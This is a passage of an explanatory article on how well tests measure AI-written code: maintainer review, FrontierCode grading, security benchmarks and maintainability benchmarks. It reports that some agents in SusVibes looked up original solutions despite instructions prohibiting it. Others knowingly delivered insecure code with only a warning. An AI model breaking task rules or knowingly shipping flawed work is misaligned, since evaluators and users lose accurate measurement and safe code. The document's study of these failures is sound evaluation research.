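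METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this. METR checked this on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Correcting for this rate hardly changed the results.

### What a 68% baseline says about the judges

Maintainers had already merged all 47 human patches, in most cases probably after contributors had revised them in response to comments. Four maintainers of the same projects would now send back about a third of these patches, so a single refusal in this study is not strong evidence that a patch is bad.

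Some of the refusals probably reflect changes in a project's standards since the original merge, and others the taste of a particular reviewer. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. They still rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and around 85% of human patches at least 80% of the way there. Much of the disagreement was therefore about minor changes, and in ordinary review a request for changes leads to another round of review.

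The looser standard of 80% makes the comparison less dependent on such disagreements. The figures for passing patches below follow from METR's average gaps.

| Maintainers' verdict | AI patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mergeable as submitted | about 37% | 68% |
| At least 80% of the way to mergeable | about 57% | about 85% |

The AI patches do clearly worse by either standard, so the reviewers' taste in finishing touches can't account for the whole gap.

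The adjusted figure of 55% is less certain than it looks. It is correct if every human patch deserved merging, if the maintainers rejected deserving AI patches exactly as often as deserving human ones, and if they never accepted a bad patch. If they instead accepted one bad patch in ten, 47% of the passing patches would have deserved merging. There were also only 47 human patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The share of passing patches that deserved merging would be 68% with the lowest of those baselines and 47% with the highest. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised a human patch from the project's history and accepted it for that reason, which would make the true baseline lower and the share of deserving AI patches higher. Even with a baseline of 55%, about a third of the passing patches would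 not have deserved merging.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems with quality and project standards. The study covers one way of running the models on part of one benchmark, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a maintainer would accept a current agent's work. The finding more likely to last is that test results and maintainers' judgments of the same patches can differ widely.

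### How FrontierCode checks what tests leave out

Having maintainers review every patch by hand is too slow for a benchmark that people want to run on each new model. In June 2026 the company Cognition released FrontierCode, which is meant to turn a maintainer's judgement into automated checks. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and trains models for it, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products.

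*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain the projects built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent also receives the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style, as a human contributor would, but has to infer from the code much of what the maintainer wants.

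Grading combines several kinds of check:

- **Hidden tests** check the patch's behaviour, as in SWE-bench. On open-ended tasks, a language model may first adapt the tests or the program to the names and wording that the agent chose. This is meant to prevent false fails of the kind that Pylint's `get_annotation` test produced.
- **Project commands** build the program and run its own style and formatting checks.
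- **Scope checks** limit which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also judge whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function.
- **The agent's own tests** run on the old code, where they must fail.
- **Rubric review** has a language model read the patch and score it against a written criterion, for example on whether the code follows the project's conventions.

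Running the agent's tests on the old code is an easy way to find empty tests. The faulty discount function in the previous section had two tests that passed despite the bug. If an agent repaired the function and submitted those two tests with the repair, the check would reject them because they also pass on the old code. A test with a 20% discount would fail on the old code, as required. The check is weaker when the task is to add a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test has no useful assertion.

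The maintainer who builds a task marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would be reason enough to refuse the merge. Correctness is always a blocker, and limits on scope or performance can be too. Other criteria, such as readability, usually affect only the score. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Three patches fail a blocker and score zero, and the other two score 80% and 90%. The pass rate is two out of five, or 40%, while the average score is 34%. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, so a FrontierCode score of 34% means that at least 34% of the attempts cleared every blocker.

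### The LOG_WARNING task

One FrontierCode task comes from `jsonschema`, a C++ tool that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems.

Some warnings run over several lines. In C++, `<<` sends text to an output stream, and `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error. The two versions below, with shortened messages, print exactly the same thing:

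```cpp
// version the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may depend on them.\n";

// version in the style of Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
```

Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version. Both versions would pass a test that compares the program's output with the expected text. The difference would appear only if someone later changed the helper. Suppose the maintainers edit `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a log file. The first version would send the whole message to the file, but the second would send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. Projects use helpers largely so that they can make such changes in one place.

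A tester who had foreseen the problem could have caught it by replacing `LOG_WARNING` with a version that writes somewhere else and checking that the whole message went there. Someone writing ordinary tests for this request would have no reason to do that. FrontierCode makes using the helper correctly on multi-line warnings a blocking criterion.

The patch scores zero on FrontierCode, the same as a patch that does nothing, but it is debatable whether it should count as a complete failure. The agent called the helper for every warning, and the request did not specify how to handle multi-line messages. A maintainer might have asked for a small correction, or even accepted the patch as it was. Output tests miss a real fault here, but its severity depends on whether anyone ever changes the helper.

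### How far to trust the grading

Cognition checks each task's criteria for errors before using the task. The developer who wrote the task imitates a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for a wrong solution that would pass. The same developer then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the criteria unfairly reject it. Devin searches for further loopholes, and a Cognition researcher reviews each task by hand. According to Lu and colleagues, these checks give FrontierCode an error rate 81% below that of SWE-Bench Pro. They describe the figure in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications, so it isn't clear which they measured.

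A language model does the rubric review, part of the scope checking and the adaptation of tests, and it can make the same mistake on all five attempts at a task. Cognition keeps the tasks private so they don't end up in models' training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

Lu and colleagues also report no score for human contributors. METR's baseline suggests that the omission matters, since real maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had merged. Cognition says that in version 2.0 of FrontierCode, released in October 2026, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of tasks, often because Cognition's audits found edge cases that the merged change handled badly. In one case an agent found a security hole in the merged code. FrontierCode may therefore hold agents to a higher standard than the projects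 applied to their human contributors.

### Thoroughness and the scores on version 2.0

Compared with version 1.1, version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blocking criteria, and has reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. Cognition also gave more weight to what it calls thoroughness, meaning conditions for correctness that the request doesn't state but that an agent can infer from the request and the codebase. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent has to find and fix both, as with the customer and supplier exports above. These criteria mostly concern behaviour, so tests can check many of them once a maintainer has thought of them.

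Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed, but by very different amounts:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, trained from Kimi K3. It came within five points of the leader on version 1.1 but was more than 20 points behind on version 2.0, so whatever interest Cognition has in the benchmark, the new version did not favor its model.

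These scores are comparable only within one version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks when FrontierCode came out in June 2026. A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.5% for the same model on the corresponding part of version 1.1. The rules had changed. For example, version 1.1 distinguishes fair from unfair use of the internet, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent that consults a source containing the solution gets zero.

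In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score can't exceed the pass rate, so at least 49.1% of the model's patches cleared every blocker, and the true share is probably somewhat higher.

Models score much higher on some benchmarks that rely on tests alone. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 47 points above its result on FrontierCode 2.0. The tasks differ as well as the grading, so this gap doesn't measure how much work passes tests but would be rejected by a maintainer. On Terminal-Bench 4, which also grades with hidden tests but has harder tasks, the same model scored 57.9%, only 15 points above its FrontierCode result. METR's comparison used older models but is more informative on this question because it graded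 the same patches with both tests and maintainer review.

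## Code that works but is not secure

Requests for code often leave out security. Someone who asks for a way to import documents rarely adds that a stranger must not be able to damage the server by uploading one. Unlike tidiness or a project's conventions, security concerns what the program does, so tests can check at least part of it. But functional tests, which check whether the requested features work, mostly cover what ordinary users do, so they can miss the unplanned inputs that an attacker looks for.

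### A document importer

Suppose a website lets users upload an archive, a single file that bundles several documents and gives each a name. The importer unpacks them into a folder:

```python
def import_archive(archive, folder):
    for item in archive:
        target = folder / item.name
        target.write_bytes(item.data)
```

A tester might try an archive with one document, one with fifty and an empty one, and the importer would handle all three. But whoever made the archive also chose the names, and a name can contain a location. Because the importer never checks that the location lies inside the folder, a hostile archive could overwrite other files on the server. A safer version refuses such documents:

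```python
def import_archive(archive, folder):
    folder = folder.resolve()
    for item in archive:
        target = (folder / item.name).resolve()
        if not target.is_relative_to(folder):
            raise ValueError("document lies outside the folder")
        target.write_bytes(item.data)
```

The `resolve` call works out a file's full location. The two versions do the same thing on every archive an ordinary user would upload, so tests with ordinary archives give the same results for both. As with the leap-year function, code coverage doesn't show what is missing.

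A program can work for practically every user and still be easy to break into. If one input in a million triggers an ordinary bug, a suite of 1,000 typical inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of including one, but only about one use in a million goes wrong. A security flaw that is just as rare can do far more harm, because attackers can study the code or keep trying until they find an input that works, and then use it as often as they like.

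Some security holes don't produce a wrong result. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's version of Django's password-checking function. If an account has no usable password, the function should return false, but only after a dummy calculation that takes about as long as a real check. The agent's version returned false immediately, which is the correct answer but lets anyone who times the responses work out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the return value would miss this even if it tried every possible input.

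### Six agents and 150 real vulnerabilities

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents leave such holes. The benchmark, LSCBench, has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these vulnerabilities, 115 came from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from holes in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability is used for three tasks: rewriting the function that contained the hole, the whole file around it, and a larger part of the project.

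The instructions describe in detail what the code must do and never mention security. When the agent finishes, two hidden test suites grade the result. The functional suite has 11 tests on average. The security suite has about 7, which attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds.

Wu and colleagues accepted a pair of test suites only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs, and dropped any task whose security tests then passed. They needed this check because many existing tests for these vulnerabilities searched the source code for certain words instead of trying an attack.

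| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both suites | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

If code must also withstand the attack, the last column is the precision of a functional pass. It has little to do with how well a model programs otherwise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the functional tests far more often than Qwen3.8-Max, but the same share of each model's working code was secure. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score.

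One of Kimi-K3's failures involved an importer for archives of configuration files. The instructions did not specify how to read each file. Kimi-K3 wrote the importer and tested it with 33 checks of its own, none of which used a malicious file. In the process, it found and fixed a fault in the handling of corrupt archives. The importer passed all 33 checks and all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used a file-reading library's default settings, which allow an uploaded file to make the server run code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted mode and passed every test.

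The agents did best on tasks where ordinary careful coding is enough to make the code secure. For memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, 34% of attempts were both functional and secure. In one such task, five of the six models wrote a loop that stopped when the list was empty, which was all that security required. The rate was 18% for access control (deciding who may do what), 2.4% for tasks where the server must refuse to fetch certain addresses for a user, and 0.7% for tasks where the program must withhold information.

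In one task of the second-worst kind, a server reads a file from an address supplied by the user. The official repair adds a check that restricts the server to a single directory, and all six models left this check out. The function does not show which files a user is allowed to read, so the agent would have had to think about who might use the server and why. Wu and colleagues suspect that training agents to pass tests contributes to this weakness, but they did not investigate whether it does.

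### Why LSCBench is no estimate for ordinary code

Every LSCBench task is one where a human programmer has already made a security mistake. For the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also ranked the candidates by the size of the repair and the project, and favoured the hardest in each language. Most everyday programming tasks don't carry a comparable risk, so the results do not show that three quarters of working AI-written code is insecure.

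The models' memory of existing code may also have lowered their scores. The security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. A new program has no vulnerable original to reproduce. However, the scores may overstate how secure the code is, because the security tests check only for the known vulnerability and code that passed both suites may contain others. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, to which the scores may not apply.

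The benchmark is better evidence about functional tests than about AI-written code in general. When a task contained a security trap, passing those tests was very weak evidence that the agent had avoided it.

An older benchmark suggests that better programming has done little to change this. SusVibes (Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) contains 186 features from Python projects, each first written insecurely by a person and later fixed. The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so about 21% of its working solutions were secure. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4% and 21.5% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Its functional score was 27 points higher, but still only about 25% of its working solutions were secure.

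Some SusVibes scores may also be too high. In 5,174 runs where agents had access to the project's history and the internet, they looked up the original implementation 16% of the time, although their instructions prohibited it. For the newer result, the researchers blocked commands that download such code.

### Applications already online

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, prompts aimed at known security weaknesses and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code it suggested, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, first published June 2026). The 2026 paper instead examines finished applications made by "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application and an AI agent builds it with little human review.

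The researchers searched GitHub for applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code and found 9,041. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of these were publicly available online. The researchers picked 200 of those at random, had AI agents search the code for vulnerabilities, and then checked each suspected vulnerability themselves. They confirmed 1,186, rated about two thirds of them high or critical in severity, and found at least one in 182 of the 200 applications.

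An ordinary test of the feature would miss many of these holes. In one application, the login code contained a note to add the password check later, and in the meantime it let in anyone who entered a registered email address. A test that logs in with the right password would still pass. In another application, the agent added an access check to new functions but left 11 older ones open.

Even a low rate of mistakes per line could produce the 91% figure, because the typical application had about 8,000 lines of code and four separate AI audits searched each one. Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable applications written by people, and their sample leaves out private code and products built with other agents. But these were real applications that anyone could reach, including one from a healthcare provider that exposed customers' information.

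To see what makes agents leave such holes, Deng and colleagues selected 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. The agent reintroduced the hole in 434 of 1,680 runs, or 26%. In 90 of those runs, it explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. A user who checks only whether the feature works would miss both the hole and any warning.

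### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to mention security in the request. Wu and colleagues reran four models on LSCBench with one extra sentence in the request, asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Passed both suites, no reminder | Passed both suites, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
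| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

With a one-sentence reminder to be secure, three of the four models improved a great deal, and functional scores hardly changed. The reminder is worth adding because it can nearly double the number of secure solutions. But even with it, only about 53% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code was secure. The results for withholding information and refusing addresses stayed close to zero, probably because "be secure" doesn't specify which data are private.

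In the experiment on repeated mistakes, the wording of the request affected how often the hole returned. With a short, plain request, it returned in 25.7% of runs. Asking for production-ready code reduced this to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Telling the agent to review its own changes barely helped (23.8%). A long request with technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. Users don't need security knowledge to ask for production-ready code, which was the most effective of these requests.

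The SusVibes results are less encouraging. The main runs already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks that passed both functional and security tests rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the functional score fell slightly. The experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and newer models may make better use of such hints.

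### Putting the attack into the test

A project can also add security tests to its suite. In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues examined how reliable such tests are. They took 347 tasks based on repaired vulnerabilities. The projects' maintainers had written security tests for these vulnerabilities, and the researchers had AI agents write a second set of tests. One agent read the public record of each vulnerability and described the harm to prevent. Another wrote tests that tried the attack in several ways and checked that the harm did not occur. The researchers then used both sets to grade 2,450 solutions that had passed the functional tests, 635 of them secure and 1,815 vulnerable.

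| | Maintainers' tests | AI-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions accepted (false passes) | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |
| Secure solutions rejected (false fails) | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Precision of a pass | 95% | 96% |

Only 26% of these working solutions were secure. When either set of security tests was added, about 95% of the solutions that passed were secure, so a test written for the right attack can be very effective.

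Of the 106 false fails from the maintainers' tests, 68 happened because a test required some detail of the original repair. For example, Keras, a machine-learning library, could run code hidden in a saved model file. The maintainers' test required an error message containing the words "arbitrary code execution". One agent's solution refused the file with a different message, and another loaded it in a restricted way that could not run hidden code. Both solutions were safe, but the maintainers' test rejected them. The AI-written test, which put harmless code in a file and checked whether the code ran, accepted both. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the maintainers' tests rejected every secure solution.

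False passes had other causes. In 23 of the 30 from the maintainers' tests, the test tried only one input or one route through the program, and the solution blocked that one but left a similar one open. In the other seven, the test could not have detected the hole. One test, for instance, checked for a hole that arises only when the program follows a redirect, but used a mock that never follows one. This second mistake was more common in the AI-written tests, where it caused 14 of the 25 false passes.

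These error rates are probably too low. The two sets of tests agreed on 93% of solutions, and the researchers treated those verdicts as correct, so a vulnerability that both sets missed does not count as an error. For the remaining solutions, they had an AI model try its own attack and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

A larger limitation is that all these tests look for a vulnerability that somebody had already found and described. A developer writing a new feature has no such description to work from. A security test can reliably keep a known vulnerability from coming back, but high precision against one known attack doesn't show that the code is secure in general.

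### Training agents to write secure code

Security tests can also help train a model. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared a more secure model with a less secure one on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. The less secure model was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk. *SecureVibe* therefore trained a mid-sized model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to identify unstated security requirements, write security tests and write secure code. After this training, one version received rewards from functional and security tests, while another learned from a copy of itself that had been given hints about the vulnerability.

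The table lists the share of tasks on which the model passed both functional and security tests, using whichever version did better on each benchmark.

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBench: build the server side of a web application | 18.5% | 33.9% |
| BaxBench: the same, 140 tasks with weakness types not in training | 10.7% | 17.9% |
| SusVibes: add a feature, 78 tasks with weakness types not in training | 7.7% | 19.2% |
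| PatchEval-Gen: add a feature | 13.3% | 15.3% |

The gain across all of BaxBench was 6.9 points. The improvement on unfamiliar weaknesses is encouraging because it suggests that the model learned more than a list of known mistakes, but the numbers are small. The count rose from 6 to 15 tasks out of 78 on SusVibes, and by two tasks out of 100 on PatchEval-Gen.

Part of the gain came from the model writing working code more often. On AutoBaxBench, its functional score rose from 34% to 51%, while the share of its working code that was secure rose from 55% to 67%. If that share had stayed at 55%, the score for passing both functional and security tests would still have reached about 28%.

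Training only on examples of secure solutions helped on AutoBaxBench, but on PatchEval-Gen it raised the functional score and lowered the share of tasks with secure solutions from 13.3% to 9.3%. The researchers think the model learned to copy how the examples implemented features but not to look for security risks.

AuraForge also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on solutions that had passed its AI-written tests. This raised the number of SusVibes tasks the model solved securely from 4 to 11 out of 186, while training on solutions selected with the maintainers' tests raised it from 4 to 9. Most of the model's working solutions were still insecure after either kind of training.

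### Scanners and the comparison with human code

A static scanner checks code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble, such as a call to a function known to be unsafe. It is fast and doesn't need anyone to write an attack first. But it can't detect a hole that lets one customer see another's invoices unless somebody has specified that this isn't allowed. Holes of this kind were the most common in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited. Scanners can also flag harmless code.

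AI auditors can look for a wider range of problems, but people still have to check what they find. In Deng and colleagues' audit, the AI agents reported 2,125 candidate problems, not counting duplicates. Checks by another agent and then by two people confirmed 56% of them.

People write insecure code too, which is a fair objection to much of the evidence above. Every SusVibes task and every public vulnerability in LSCBench began with a human mistake. These tasks can't be used to compare AI fairly with human programmers, because researchers selected cases where the first human version was insecure. Comparing human and AI code requires a broader sample, and researchers usually rely on scanners for the comparison.

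Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected human-written functions from open-source projects and had AI models write versions from each function's description. They scanned 787,562 pairs. The AI versions had more security findings in Python and Java, and more severe ones, but fewer high-severity memory errors in C. Most of the models were older. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks selected as especially prone to problems, and the scanner reported security findings on about a third.

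The difference looks smaller in code that developers kept. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for code that developers had credited to an AI tool in comments, and compared it with older human code of similar length from the same projects. Across more than 50 measures, the differences were much smaller than earlier laboratory studies had found, and the security results varied by programming language.

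Other figures are harder to interpret. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a study in which Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI. They found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. This is far below the failure rates on LSCBench, as one would expect of ordinary code, but it covers only what automatic tools can detect and is given without a comparable figure for human-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of a sample of vulnerabilities to people, but people may also have written most of the code, so this doesn't show that they make more mistakes per line.

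These comparisons don't show that AI-written code is consistently less secure than human code. They also don't make passing functional tests better evidence of security, since the vulnerable human code in LSCBench passed the same tests. And they apply mainly to code that a developer decided to keep, perhaps after reading and correcting it. Mao and colleagues think such careful use may explain why they found so little difference, but someone who accepts an agent's work because the tests passed hasn't checked the code this way.

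## Code that becomes hard to change

Most programs need changes long after they first work, because users want new features, rules change, and the libraries the programs use release new versions. Maintainability is how easily and safely somebody can make the next change. Running a test suite once can't measure it, because two pieces of code that behave the same today get the same result even if one will be harder to change, as with the two ways of using `LOG_WARNING`.

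### One delivery rule in three places

Suppose a shop charges for delivery by country and weight, and adds 10 euros for any parcel over 20 kilograms. One way to write this repeats the calculation for each country:

```python
def delivery_price(country, weight):
    if country == "FR":
        price = 5 + 2 * weight
        if weight > 20:
            price = price + 10
        return price
    elif country == "DE":
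        price = 4 + 2 * weight
        if weight > 20:
            price = price + 10
        return price
    elif country == "ES":
        price = 6 + 3 * weight
        if weight > 20:
            price = price + 10
        return price
```

Another keeps the rates in a table and shares the calculation:

```python
RATES = {"FR": (5, 2), "DE": (4, 2), "ES": (6, 3)}

def delivery_price(country, weight):
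    base, per_kilo = RATES[country]
    price = base + per_kilo * weight
    if weight > 20:
        price = price + 10
    return price
```

Both give the same price for every parcel to the three countries, so they pass or fail any test of those prices together. The difference appears when the shop changes its rules:

| New requirement | Copied calculation | Shared calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The surcharge starts at 15 kilograms | 3 edits | 1 edit |
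| The shop also delivers to Italy | 5 new lines | 1 new table entry |
| Spain no longer has a surcharge | 1 edit | 1 edit |

With 30 countries, lowering the limit in the copied version would take 30 edits, and one is easy to miss. If the tests cover heavy parcels only for France, they will pass even if Spanish customers still get the old limit. But copying makes some changes easier. Removing the Spanish surcharge means deleting two lines in the copied version, while the shared version needs a special case. The better structure depends on which changes are coming, and the programmer usually has to guess.

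### What a tool can measure

A tool can find duplicated code by searching for repeated blocks. It can also calculate a function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. The copied version makes six decisions, three about countries and three about weight, so its complexity is 7. The shared version's is 2. Every new country adds 2 to the copied version and nothing to the shared one. Cognitive complexity, a related measure, counts nested decisions more heavily. A tool can also check every import against a project's dependency rules, such as one that forbids the price calculations from using the code that draws web pages.

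There is some evidence that such scores track development time and defects. One such score is CodeHealth, a structural score from the company CodeScene. According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), Tornhill and Borg analysed 39 commercial codebases in 2022 and found that low-scoring files took considerably longer to develop and contained more defects.

Whether a design is good remains a matter of judgement. A tool will flag the three copied surcharges, but it can't determine whether the shop has one rule or three rules that happen to agree this year. If the countries' surcharges are about to diverge, merging the code would be a mistake. A programmer can also lower every complexity score without making the next change easier, by cutting a long function into twenty fragments that make sense only together. A language model can judge such questions, as in FrontierCode's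 rubric review, but with the same risk of error.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems whose requirements grow in stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rework it both times languages are added.

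At each checkpoint the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only the program's outward behaviour, which leaves the internal structure to the agent. Hidden tests then check the result, and two measures track the code's structure. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the extent to which complexity piles up in a few large functions. To calculate it, Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a mass:

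mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The copied delivery function has 16 lines, so its mass is 7 × 4 = 28, while the shared one has a mass of about 5. Adding two more countries would raise the copied function's complexity to 11. A program containing only that function would then go from 0% to 100% eroded, so the measure can jump sharply in small programs.

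None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without those older tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 let the program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which contained a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

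Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 human-maintained Python projects. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the human projects, and a verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The measures rose at least five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this comparison is rough because each agent step is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project's history may be a small correction.

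Some of the gap reflects what agents do when nobody asks for tidy code. When the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. The code started out better but still deteriorated in most cases. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints with this prompt, 18 (9.2%) instead of 29 (14.8%).

Later models have improved only partly. The *Software Engineering* page of Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% of checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%. Opus 5.5 passed the tests of explicitly requested behaviour at 74.0% of checkpoints, up from a best of 67.3% in the original study. But its erosion was 0.70 and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.56, both higher than GPT 5.5's 0.49, so there is no sign that newer models structure their code better without being asked.

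### Months of project history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from human code instead. Each of its 100 tasks gives the agents an old version of a Python project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. A later release of the benchmark has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

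The score after each round is the share of the gap between the old version and the goal that the agents have closed. If the old version passes 100 tests and the goal is 150, code that passes 120 scores (120 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.4. Code that passes only 90 scores −0.1 because it has lost a tenth of the original 100. The final score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Within each company, newer models always scored higher, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. Most models still finished fewer than half the tasks, and most broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of them. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided breaking any working tests in more than half the tasks. However, the programmer agent isn't allowed to run tests in this benchmark, and an agent in ordinary use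 would catch some of this damage itself.

On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models wrote code that beat the human code on Pylint's score for conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. A project that enforces only style rules could therefore get code that looks clean but is hard to change.

I think the main score measures persistence more than maintainability. The goal is fixed from the start, and a stronger model will close more of the gap in later rounds whether or not its earlier changes left the code easy to extend.

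### Long engineering tasks

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used much larger steps. The benchmark, released in November, has 69 tasks in nine programming languages. Each task has 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it, one version at a time, to 5.5. Each upgrade has to preserve whatever the new version leaves unchanged, but some also reverse earlier requirements. Lua 5.3, for example, introduces a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations.

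The nine models included several of the strongest available. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts and passing 56.8% of individual steps. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.8% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 6.9%. No model completed any attempt on 38 of the tasks. Version upgrades were the hardest kind of work, with a completion rate of 2.9% across all models, compared with 15.0% for making existing code faster.

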